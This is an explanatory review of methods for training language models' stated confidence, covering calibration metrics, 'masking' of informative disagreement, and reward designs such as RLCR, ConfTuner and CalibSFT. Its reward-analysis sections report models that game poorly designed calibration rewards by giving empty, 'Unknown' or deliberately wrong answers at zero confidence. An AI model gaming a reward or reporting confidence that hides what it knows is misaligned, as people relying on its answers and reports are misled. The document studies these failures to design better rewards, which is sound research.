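# Training a language model's stated confidence toward one target: honest reporting or masked disagreement

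## Four confidence signals and what it means to mask their disagreement

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its wrong answers can read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers and developers therefore often ask the model to state, as a number or a phrase, how likely its answer is to be right. Users can then decide what to check, and software can pass doubtful answers to a person. But models tend to state high confidence whatever the question. Their token probabilities, repeated answers and internal activations also each suggest a level of confidence, which often differs from the stated one.

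Since 2022, developers have trained models to match their stated confidence to one of these quantities. The stated confidence may then reflect the model's other signals, or it may only agree with the one quantity that evaluators check. Telling these outcomes apart requires some definitions.

### One question and four signals

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The right answer is Glasgow. The model answered York and gave its confidence as 85 out of 100.

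The 85 is the model's *stated confidence*. The prompt asks for an answer and a number, and the model gives both as ordinary text. Models can also state their confidence in words. Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, gave models a scale from "very certain" to "very uncertain" and mapped the replies to values between 1 and 0. Stated confidence requires access only to the text interface, and it is the signal that users see. It also depends on how the question is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested three formats on five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters: a number from 0 to 100, five verbal labels, and a choice to answer or pass under a penalty for errors. The rank correlations between formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, far below the 0.60 they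 had set in advance as the threshold for a stable quantity. The problem looks milder in two commercial models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, used equivalent wording to ask these models again about the same fixed answers to 99 trivia questions, and the scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. Even so, the change in wording alone moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8.

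*Answer probability* is the probability that the model generates a given answer. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. Long answers would score low just because of their length, so many researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. On multiple-choice questions, Kumar and colleagues divided the probability of the chosen option by the sum of the probabilities of all the options.

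Answer probability is less objective than it looks. It applies to a specific wording, so a claim with many paraphrases can have a low probability in each of them, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. It also depends on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The mean answer probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, and the ranking of the answers also changed. In a reasoning model, the preceding text includes the chain of thought, where York may already appear several times.

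*Sampled agreement* is the share of answers that match the given one when the model is asked the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If seven of ten runs on the City of Culture question had ended in York, York's sampled agreement would be 0.7. The method needs only text access, but each sample takes more compute, and someone has to decide when two differently worded answers are the same. It also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers per question, and all three repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Sonnet 5's eight.

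The remaining signal comes from a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Here, the probe predicts the chance that an answer is correct. Xi and colleagues took the hidden state *h* at the last token before the final answer and fitted a logistic regression, *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), to graded answers from 10,000 trivia questions. The function σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe does not change the language model. For York, the probe gave 0.665.

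Because the weights *w* come from graded answers, a good probe shows that hidden states contain information about correctness, but not whether the model uses it. The information may even be shallow. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, and found the earliest layer where each probe became informative. In 9 of 11 factual-recall settings, the probe at that layer did no better than a classifier that saw only the question's words.

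The four signals require different levels of access to the model. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, separates black-box methods, which need only a model's outputs, from white-box methods, which need token probabilities, hidden states or weights. Stated confidence and sampled agreement are black-box signals. Probes need hidden states, which text-only interfaces do not provide. Answer probability needs token probabilities, which many closed models' interfaces could once return as logarithms, but this access has shrunk. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) notes that many closed models do not return them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists the log-probability field as always empty, and a reply to J_Kvt in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* confirms that Gemini 3 models no longer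 fill it. The evidence for OpenAI's models is weaker. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* report refusals for reasoning models and partial success with reasoning switched off. So an outside evaluator of a closed model can often compare stated confidence only with correctness and sampled agreement.

### Scoring a confidence signal

York is wrong, but that does not settle whether 0.85 or 0.665 was the better number. Even if 0.665 is well calibrated, answers given that confidence are wrong about a third of the time, so judging a confidence signal takes many answers.

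A signal has good *calibration* when answers with confidence *p* are correct a fraction *p* of the time, or Pr(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

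Here n_b is the number of answers in group *b* and N is the total. A value of 0 is perfect. The *Brier score* is the mean of (confidence − outcome)² over all answers, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Developers also use it as a training reward because it is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is best when the reported probability equals the true one.

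Neither number directly measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure that with *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so squeezing or stretching the scale doesn't change it. A probe can therefore be well calibrated and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, or separate them well while being badly calibrated, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) notes.

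The Brier score combines both properties. When one groups answers by their exact confidence value, it splits into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy in the groups, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy. Uncertainty equals *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the overall accuracy. ECE corresponds to the reliability term alone, so a model can have a perfect ECE with zero resolution.

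No signal is best in every case on these measures. In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Sonnet 5, while agreement with three extra samples had 0.765 and 0.790. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found sampled agreement slightly ahead for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard science questions, with a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence. On 50 competition mathematics problems, every signal was weak. Both studies are small, but they fit the request in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that every evaluation state which signal it tests.

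Another property, *faithfulness*, is a match between stated confidence and the model's own uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. If the model's own uncertainty about York was 0.85, then "85" was a faithful report of a mistake. That uncertainty is hard to measure, so researchers have to use one of the other signals in its place. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) uses sampled agreement. For 13 models, it averages this agreement over the sentences containing each hedge, such as "I think". The averages for different hedges were similar, and they changed from one dataset to the next. By this measure the models' hedges are not very faithful, though using another signal could change that result.

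### Numerical and informative disagreement

Two signals are in *numerical disagreement* when they give different values for the same answer, such as 0.85 and 0.665 for York. This is easy to measure but proves little. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings differ at almost every temperature, yet they carry the same information.

Something similar happens in confidence training. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sampled several answers per question and computed the share that matched the most frequent one. They then converted each share into the accuracy that answers with such a share actually had. If answers with an agreement of 0.9 are right 70% of the time, the training label becomes 0.7. The label contradicts the agreement score on paper, yet as long as different shares lead to different labels,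 anyone who knows the conversion can recover one from the other. (They also added a little noise to the labels, to discourage memorisation.)

A good summary of several signals can fall outside their range. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right and that, for one answer, the probe reading alone would justify a confidence of 0.9 and sampled agreement alone would justify 0.75. Suppose also that the two signals are independent among right answers and among wrong ones. The starting odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The probe reading alone would raise them to 9, a factor of 6, and agreement alone would raise them to 3, a factor of 2. Together they give odds of 1.5 × 6 × 2 = 18, or a probability of about 0.95. A model that stated 0.95 would be using both signals fully, even though its stated confidence would be higher than either signal alone would justify.

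Stated confidence can also differ from answer probability without being wrong. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, hidden states just after the answer explain much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities do not. If some of that variation tracks correctness, training that closes the gap could remove information about whether answers are correct.

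*Informative disagreement* is a stricter notion. It exists when, among answers with the same stated confidence, another signal still predicts which are correct. If C is stated confidence and S is the other signal, this means that Pr(correct | C = *c*, S = *s*) changes with *s* while *c* stays fixed. The summary of 0.95 leaves no informative disagreement, because the probe reading and the agreement score add no information about correctness beyond the combined probability. A model that stated 0.95 for every answer would leave some, because the other signals would still help predict which answers are correct.

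The *target* is the quantity that training pushes stated confidence to match. *Masking* occurs when training removes the measured mismatch between stated confidence and its target, but informative disagreement with another signal remains. The term describes a result of training and does not imply that a developer or model intended it. Whether masking has occurred also depends on which other signal is considered. For example, a confidence report can fully reflect answer probability and still omit much of what a probe can read.

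### A hundred questions

In this example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A probe assigns 0.9 to 60 of the answers, 54 of them right, and 0.15 to the other 40, 6 of them right. The probe is perfectly calibrated, since 54/60 = 0.9 and 6/40 = 0.15. The model initially states 0.9 for every answer. Developers then train its stated confidence toward correctness, after which it states 0.6 for every answer. The table also shows another outcome the same training could have had, in which the model states 0.8 where the probe gives 0.9, and 0.3 where the probe gives 0.15.

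| Confidence report | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Mean gap to probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all (before training) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 for all (after training) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 or 0.3 (alternative outcome) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.875 | 0.12 |
| The probe itself | 0 | 0.105 | 0.875 | 0 |

The first two rows follow from simple arithmetic. Before training, confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30 in the only group, and the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. After training, the gap is zero and the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, which is exactly the uncertainty term. The whole improvement comes from reliability, and resolution stays at zero.

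Training does help, because a stated confidence of 0.6 matches the answers' average accuracy and warns a reader who would have trusted 40 wrong answers at 0.9. But the warning is the same for all hundred answers. Someone who acts only on answers above 0.7 would have accepted all of them before training and accepts none after it, whereas the probe would have picked out 60 answers, 54 of them right. Among answers with a stated confidence of 0.6, those with a high probe reading are right 90% of the time and those with a low reading 15% of the time. This is masking, because training removed the measured mismatch with the target but left the informative disagreement intact.

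The mean gap between stated confidence and the probe does not help detect masked disagreement. Before training, the gap was 0 on 60 answers and 0.75 on the other 40, for a mean of 0.30. After training, it is 0.3 on the 60 and 0.45 on the 40, for a mean of 0.36. An evaluator using this mean would conclude that training had moved the two signals further apart, even though stated confidence separates right from wrong answers exactly as poorly as before, and the probe exactly as well. ECE does not help either, because the flat 0.6 scores better on it than the alternative report in the third row. That report is somewhat miscalibrated, but it preserves all the information in the probe reading, and its Brier score is half that of the flat 0.6.

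An AUROC of 0.5 shows that the flat report fails to discriminate between correct and incorrect answers, but not whether the model had any better information to report. Only a second signal can show that the report left something out. In a real model, both signals are noisy and take many values, so distinguishing masking from good summarising requires tests designed for that purpose.

Measured data closely parallel this arithmetic. Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals on the same 842 questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly. After a calibration step, stated confidence had a much better ECE than sampled agreement (0.037 against 0.070), but worse resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Its ECE was low because its values clustered near the overall accuracy. In 9 of the 10 combinations of model and task, they never rose above 0.50.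 Nobody had trained these models to state a calibrated number, so this is not masking in the strict sense, but it shows that nearly constant confidence can have a good ECE outside a constructed example.

### From GPT-3 to the four targets now in use

The first experiments in training a model's stated confidence used models that developers have since replaced. In 2022 Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each training example paired a question and GPT-3's own answer with a confidence label equal to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. They knew this was crude, because an easy problem within a hard type would get a low label. On new problems with several right answers each, the trained confidence had a mean squared error (the Brier score) of 0.220, against 0.374 for answer probability and 0.341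 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, answer probability did best with 0.104, while the trained confidence scored 0.155, no better than the constant's 0.153.

Lin and colleagues regarded this as a step toward honest models, meaning models that can accurately communicate what they represent internally. They also recognized that calibration does not guarantee honesty, since a model could achieve it by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share.

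In 2024 Kumar and colleagues compared a model's stated certainty with its own answer probabilities instead of with correctness. They coined the term *confidence-probability alignment* for the rank correlation between the two, and measured it on five multiple-choice datasets without training any models. GPT-4 had the highest average, 0.42, while the original GPT-3 stayed near zero. Rank correlation is more forgiving than a numerical gap because it depends only on whether the two signals put answers in the same order. But the comparison suggested a new training goal, agreement between stated certainty and a quantity inside the model.

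Developers and researchers now use four targets. Correctness is the oldest. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train reasoning models with the usual reward for a right answer plus a Brier term for the stated confidence. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) targets answer probability. It adopts the 2024 measure and trains stated confidence toward it, regardless of whether answers are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses sampled agreement as its labels. After training on ten samples per question, the small open model Gemma 3 4B almost always reported one of two confidence values, with an AUROC of 0.774 on unseen trivia questions. Steyvers and colleagues also start from agreement, but they convert it to accuracy, so their target depends on correctness too.

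The fourth target is a *probe readout*, which also depends indirectly on correctness because the probe is trained on graded answers. Xi and colleagues use the probe to score the model's own sampled answers, replace each stated confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tune the model on the edited responses. In the City of Culture example, they changed the stated confidence from 85 to 66 and kept the answer, York.

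## Rewarding stated confidence for matching correctness

Of the four targets, correctness is the only one that lies outside the model. A grader compares each answer with a reference, so developers don't have to decide which internal signal represents the model's real uncertainty. The main method is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), from Damani and colleagues. In reinforcement learning, the model samples several responses to a question, a formula scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The usual formula for reasoning models gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a justified answer, and stated confidence has no effect. RLCR subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence *q*:

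reward = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

The term 1[correct] equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.1, the reward for a wrong answer is −0.01.

### The best number to report

Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right. With probability *p* the model earns 1 − (1 − q)², and otherwise it earns −q². The expected reward is

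p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is the squared gap between the stated confidence *q* and the true probability *p*, so the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the answer most likely to be right also has the highest expected reward. An answer with a 0.8 chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.64, and one with a 0.3 chance has 0.09. Damani and colleagues prove both properties, so the calibration term does not reduce accuracy, at least at the optimum.

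Once the model has written an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so Damani and colleagues treat *p* as the probability that it is correct, as judged by a predictor with limited information and computing power. A model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones has a different *p* for each, so it can get a higher reward than a model that can't.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, connect such rewards to a quiz with a threshold *t*. A right answer scores 1, passing scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. Stating a confidence of *q* is equivalent to answering every quiz with a threshold below *q* and passing on the rest. RLCR's reward is exactly the sum of the scores across all thresholds,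 each weighted by 2(1 − t). A model therefore loses expected reward if it is overconfident and answers quizzes it should pass on, or if it is underconfident and skips quizzes with a positive expected score.

### When a deliberate error pays

The reward needs its correctness term. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that accurately reports the probability p that its answer is correct earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.24 at p = 0.6. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence has no squared error, so it earns 0, the highest possible score, which a right answer can match only if it is certain to be right.

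With a bonus for correctness, some scoring rules still reward deliberate errors. The logarithmic score gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected score with a bonus of 1 is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.648, so a deliberate error with zero confidence, which scores 0, is again the better choice. At p = 0.5, a sincere attempt has an expected score of −0.19.

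Damani and colleagues derive the general condition that the bonus must be at least S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) for every *p*, where S(p, 1) is the penalty on a right answer at confidence *p* and S(p, 0) is the penalty on a wrong one. For the Brier score, this difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. If the Brier penalty is doubled, a bonus of 1 is too small, and the expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative for *p* between 0 and 0.5. For the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p). This grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

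Models sometimes find this loophole in training. When Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier term alone, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. It was perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score and ECE of zero, but its accuracy was also zero. They also built a guessing game in which a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next draw. With the bonus and the logarithmic score, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with confidence 0. With RLCR's reward, it guessed correctly 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, the logarithmic version did not collapse and reached 59.5% accuracy, against 62.1% for RLCR.

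Tan and colleagues found the collapse on real datasets in 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards and split the results by question difficulty. They modified HotpotQA by removing two random paragraphs from each question, so the model sometimes lacked the text it needed. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, medium | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
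|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + log score | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness + doubled Brier | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| RLCR's reward | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |

On modified HotpotQA, the doubled Brier penalty reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This is as expected, since a deliberate error earns more reward on average only when the chance of success is low. Some models answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. Accuracy under RLCR's reward stayed close to that of correctness-only training throughout. Tan and colleagues fixed the logarithmic reward by shrinking its penalty until the condition held for every confidence above 1/203, and accuracy recovered.

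The theory predicts the mathematics results less well. Hard BigMath problems have a success rate of about 32%, so deliberate errors should have increased the reward there too, yet accuracy hardly fell under the doubled Brier penalty. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when the collapse occurs. The theorem only identifies which behaviour receives the highest reward, and a model may never produce that behaviour during training. The same limitation applies to the good behaviour RLCR is meant to produce.

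### What an informative signal is worth

RLCR's average reward is accuracy minus the Brier score, so the three terms of the Brier score show what the reward pays for. A group of answers with stated confidence *c* and accuracy *g* has a mean squared error of

(c − g)² + g(1 − g)

Averaged over the groups, the first part is reliability and the second is the variation in outcomes within groups, which equals uncertainty minus resolution.

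In the hundred-question example, uncertainty is 0.24. The probe's two groups, of 60 and 40 answers, give it a resolution of 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0.15 − 0.6)² = 0.054 + 0.081 = 0.135.

| Confidence report | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Mean RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 or 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.135 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
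| The probe's values | 0 | 0.135 | 0.24 − 0.135 = 0.105 | 0.495 |

Always reporting 0.6 loses 0.135 of reward. More generally, whenever informative disagreement with another signal remains, splitting a group by that signal raises the resolution and so the reward. A model that can use the signal could therefore earn more. Masking does not maximize this reward, and where it occurs, either training stopped before reaching the optimum or its result did not carry over to new questions.

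The model must be able to compute the signal while it writes the confidence. Hidden states are available at that point, but sampled agreement depends on other runs, so the model can use it only to the extent that its hidden states let it predict those runs. The reward is also averaged over the training questions, so it doesn't guarantee that confidence will match correctness on other kinds of questions. The model can raise its average reward by 0.09 just by stating 0.6 instead of 0.9 on every question, but gaining the further 0.135 is harder because the model must distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

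### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers had removed neither of the two paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions, one in another third, and both in the rest. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong, and then stated a confidence between 0 and 1. A comparison model received only the correctness reward and wasn't trained to state confidence, so the researchers appended a sentence asking for a number. They tested both models on HotpotQA questions with all the necessary text and on six other datasets of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense questions.

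| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model used the whole range of confidence values, and its AUROC of 0.69 rules out reporting the same confidence for every answer. But a constant confidence could have produced most of the improvement in the HotpotQA Brier score. At an accuracy of 62.1%, always reporting 0.621 would score 0.621 × 0.379 ≈ 0.235, which accounts for about 0.135 of the total drop from 0.37 to 0.21. Separating right from wrong answers contributed the remaining 0.025 or so.

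Even that remainder disappears for two other models trained the same way. OLMo-2-7B reached a Brier score of 0.24 on HotpotQA, about what a constant confidence would score, and Qwen3-8B reached 0.28, which is worse. Both had an AUROC of 0.58. The comparison unfairly favors the constant, because choosing it requires knowing the test accuracy in advance. Still, it shows that a large fall in the Brier score can be weak evidence of discrimination.

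The averages over other datasets also hide errors in opposite directions. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the RLCR model was right 12.1% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34, almost all of it from overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, mostly from underconfidence. The correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because it was nearly always confident and the questions were easy. Comparing only ECE on that dataset would favor the less informative model, since the correctness-only model's AUROC was 0.50, against 0.73 for RLCR.

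### Confidence in answers that exclude each other

Damani and colleagues also used a check that requires no reference answers. They sampled several responses to a question, averaged the stated confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the sum should not exceed 1, and it should equal 1 when the sampled answers cover every possibility. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's sums clustered around 1. On unfamiliar datasets, its sums exceeded 1 but were closer to 1 than the correctness-only model's.

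This check can expose some models that state the same confidence for every answer and still have an ECE of zero. If a model always states 0.6, its confidences sum to 1.2 when its samples contain two different answers, and to 1.8 when they contain three. But the check can't detect a mistake that the model repeats in every sample, and a model that gives 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.1 to the right one passes. A sum near 1 therefore shows that the reports are coherent with each other, but not that the model used all its information about correctness.

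### Which other signals the experiments measured

Showing that an RLCR model masks disagreement would require finding informative disagreement between its stated confidence and another signal from the same model. The main comparisons by Damani and colleagues do not test for this, because their probe and answer-probability baseline both used the correctness-only model. The probe read that model's final-layer hidden states, and the baseline averaged its probabilities over the answer tokens. On HotpotQA, the answer probability had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence, while the probe had an AUROC of 0.55. The two models gave different answers, so the comparison cannot show what the RLCR model left out of its stated confidence.

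One experiment did use signals from the RLCR model itself, sampling several answers and comparing ways of choosing among them. Weighting votes by stated confidence worked better than plain voting, so stated confidence contained information that agreement among the answers did not. Weighted voting also worked better than taking the most confident answer, which suggests that disagreement among the answers was informative beyond their individual confidences. However, noise in the highest of many confidences could produce the same result, and the experiment did not compare answers with equal stated confidence.

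After training on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.67 on three mathematics datasets. A separate 7B classifier that read the correctness-only model's solutions had the same ECE but an AUROC of 0.78. RLCR and the correctness-only model each solved about 73% of the problems, so solutions of this quality seem to contain usable evidence of their correctness that RLCR's stated confidence did not reflect. In another run, the researchers first fine-tuned the base model on 500 solutions with detailed uncertainty analyses, written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1, and then applied the same reward. This raised the AUROC to 0.78. The analyses contained no confidence scores and the reward had the same optimum in both runs, so the improvement came from the different starting point.

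### Training only the confidence

Two other methods keep the answer fixed and train only the confidence number that follows it, so training can't teach the model to give wrong answers deliberately for a better score.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this without reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, they read the probability it assigns to each possible confidence token, from 0 to *N*, with *N* either 100 or 9. They rescale these probabilities to sum to 1 and call them q₀ to q_N. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

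loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/N)²

This *tokenized Brier score* is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its confidence from these probabilities. Suppose the answer is wrong and the model gives 90 a probability of 0.7 and 50 a probability of 0.3. The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642, and moving probability from 90 to 50 lowers it. The expected loss is linear in the qᵢ, so the minimum puts all the probability on the token closest to the true chance of being right. In a perfectly trained model, the spread of probability over confidence tokens therefore carries no information about uncertainty.

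ConfTuner needs one graded answer per question, and 2,000 HotpotQA questions were enough for training. Its effect varies a lot between models. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. AUROC rose for all three models, most for Ministral, from 0.52 to 0.79.

Li and colleagues also trained a single linear layer on the last hidden state of the original Llama model, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This readout had an average AUROC of 0.656 over five datasets, compared with 0.674 for ConfTuner, so most of the information in ConfTuner's stated confidence was already available before training. The comparison does not test whether the trained model's own states contain more.

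*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning with the logarithmic score. The model first answers, then states its confidence as an integer from 0 to 10, and only this second step affects training. The integer is converted to a probability *q*, and the reward is ln *q* if the answer is correct and ln(1 − *q*) if it is wrong. *q* is clipped slightly away from 0 and 1, where the penalty would become infinite. Confident errors are penalized much more severely than under the Brier score. For a wrong answer at 0.99, the penalty is about 4.6, compared with 0.98 under Brier. The best report is still the true probability that the answer is correct, up to the clipping.

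Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, compared Rewarding Doubt with RLCR by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with each method. On eight mathematics benchmarks, RLCR had the better ECE, at 0.145 against 0.169 for Rewarding Doubt. On eight non-mathematics benchmarks, Rewarding Doubt had the better ECE, at 0.240 against 0.312 for RLCR. The two methods had similar AUROCs on both sets.

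Two proper scores can thus have the same optimum and still produce different models. Tan and colleagues found this across a family of proper rewards. Every reward except the correctness-only one at one end was highest only at q = p, but the rewards differed in whether they penalised overconfidence or underconfidence more. In most of their experiments, models trained with rewards that penalised overconfidence less ended up more overconfident. If training had reached the optimum, the choice among the strictly proper rewards would not have mattered.

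### The confidence values a model starts with

Training can fail to fully match stated confidence to correctness, partly because reinforcement learning only scores what the model writes. Wang and colleagues call the distribution of a model's stated confidence before this training its *confidence prior*. In Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B, fewer than 5% of responses to training questions had a confidence below 0.5, and the models gave wrong answers the same few high values as right ones.

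Their analysis treats each confidence value as an option that the model picks with some probability πᵢ. Let uᵢ be the expected reward of option *i* and J the average over all options. The expected push on option *i* during training is

πᵢ (uᵢ − J)

A confidence value that the model rarely states gets only a weak push, even if it is the best option. For example, if an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 with probability 0.99 and 0.3 with probability 0.01, the push toward 0.3 is about 0.004. If the model chose the two values equally often, the push would be 0.106, or 25 times as strong. In practice the model may get no push toward 0.3, since only 8% of eight-sample batches would include that value. ConfTuner's loss has a gradient of the same form. It avoids the sampling problem by computing the loss over all values at once, but rare values still receive weak updates.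 The formula treats each answer in isolation, but a real network shares its weights across questions and can learn from one about another. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining slow progress than for predicting where training will end.

Training runs by Wang and colleagues fit this account. They trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and two other confidence rewards, one of them DCPO. During training, ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models learned to lower their confidence overall without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a milder form of the flat-report pattern.

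RLCR's results look better in the final tests. Its AUROC was 0.824 on the mathematics benchmarks, against 0.719 for the untrained model, and 0.694 against 0.657 on the other benchmarks. The training and test figures may differ because training skipped questions that the model always or never solved. On the remaining questions, difficulty gives fewer clues about which answers are right. Even in the tests, RLCR's confidence changed too little with difficulty. From MATH-500 to the harder MinervaMath, accuracy fell by 39 percentage points, but mean confidence fell by only about 10.

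Wang and colleagues then changed the starting point and kept the reward. Their method, CalibSFT, samples 50 responses to each training question and replaces the confidence in each response with

0.5 × (share of the 50 that are right) + 0.5 × 1[correct]

For a question with a success rate of 0.4, right answers get a confidence label of 0.7 and wrong ones get 0.2. The average is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the labels are calibrated for the question overall and still separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of examples for each confidence value. The model learned which confidence to state from all the examples, but learned how to reason only from the correct ones. The researchers then trained it with RLCR.

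| RLCR on Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the original model | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| After CalibSFT | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

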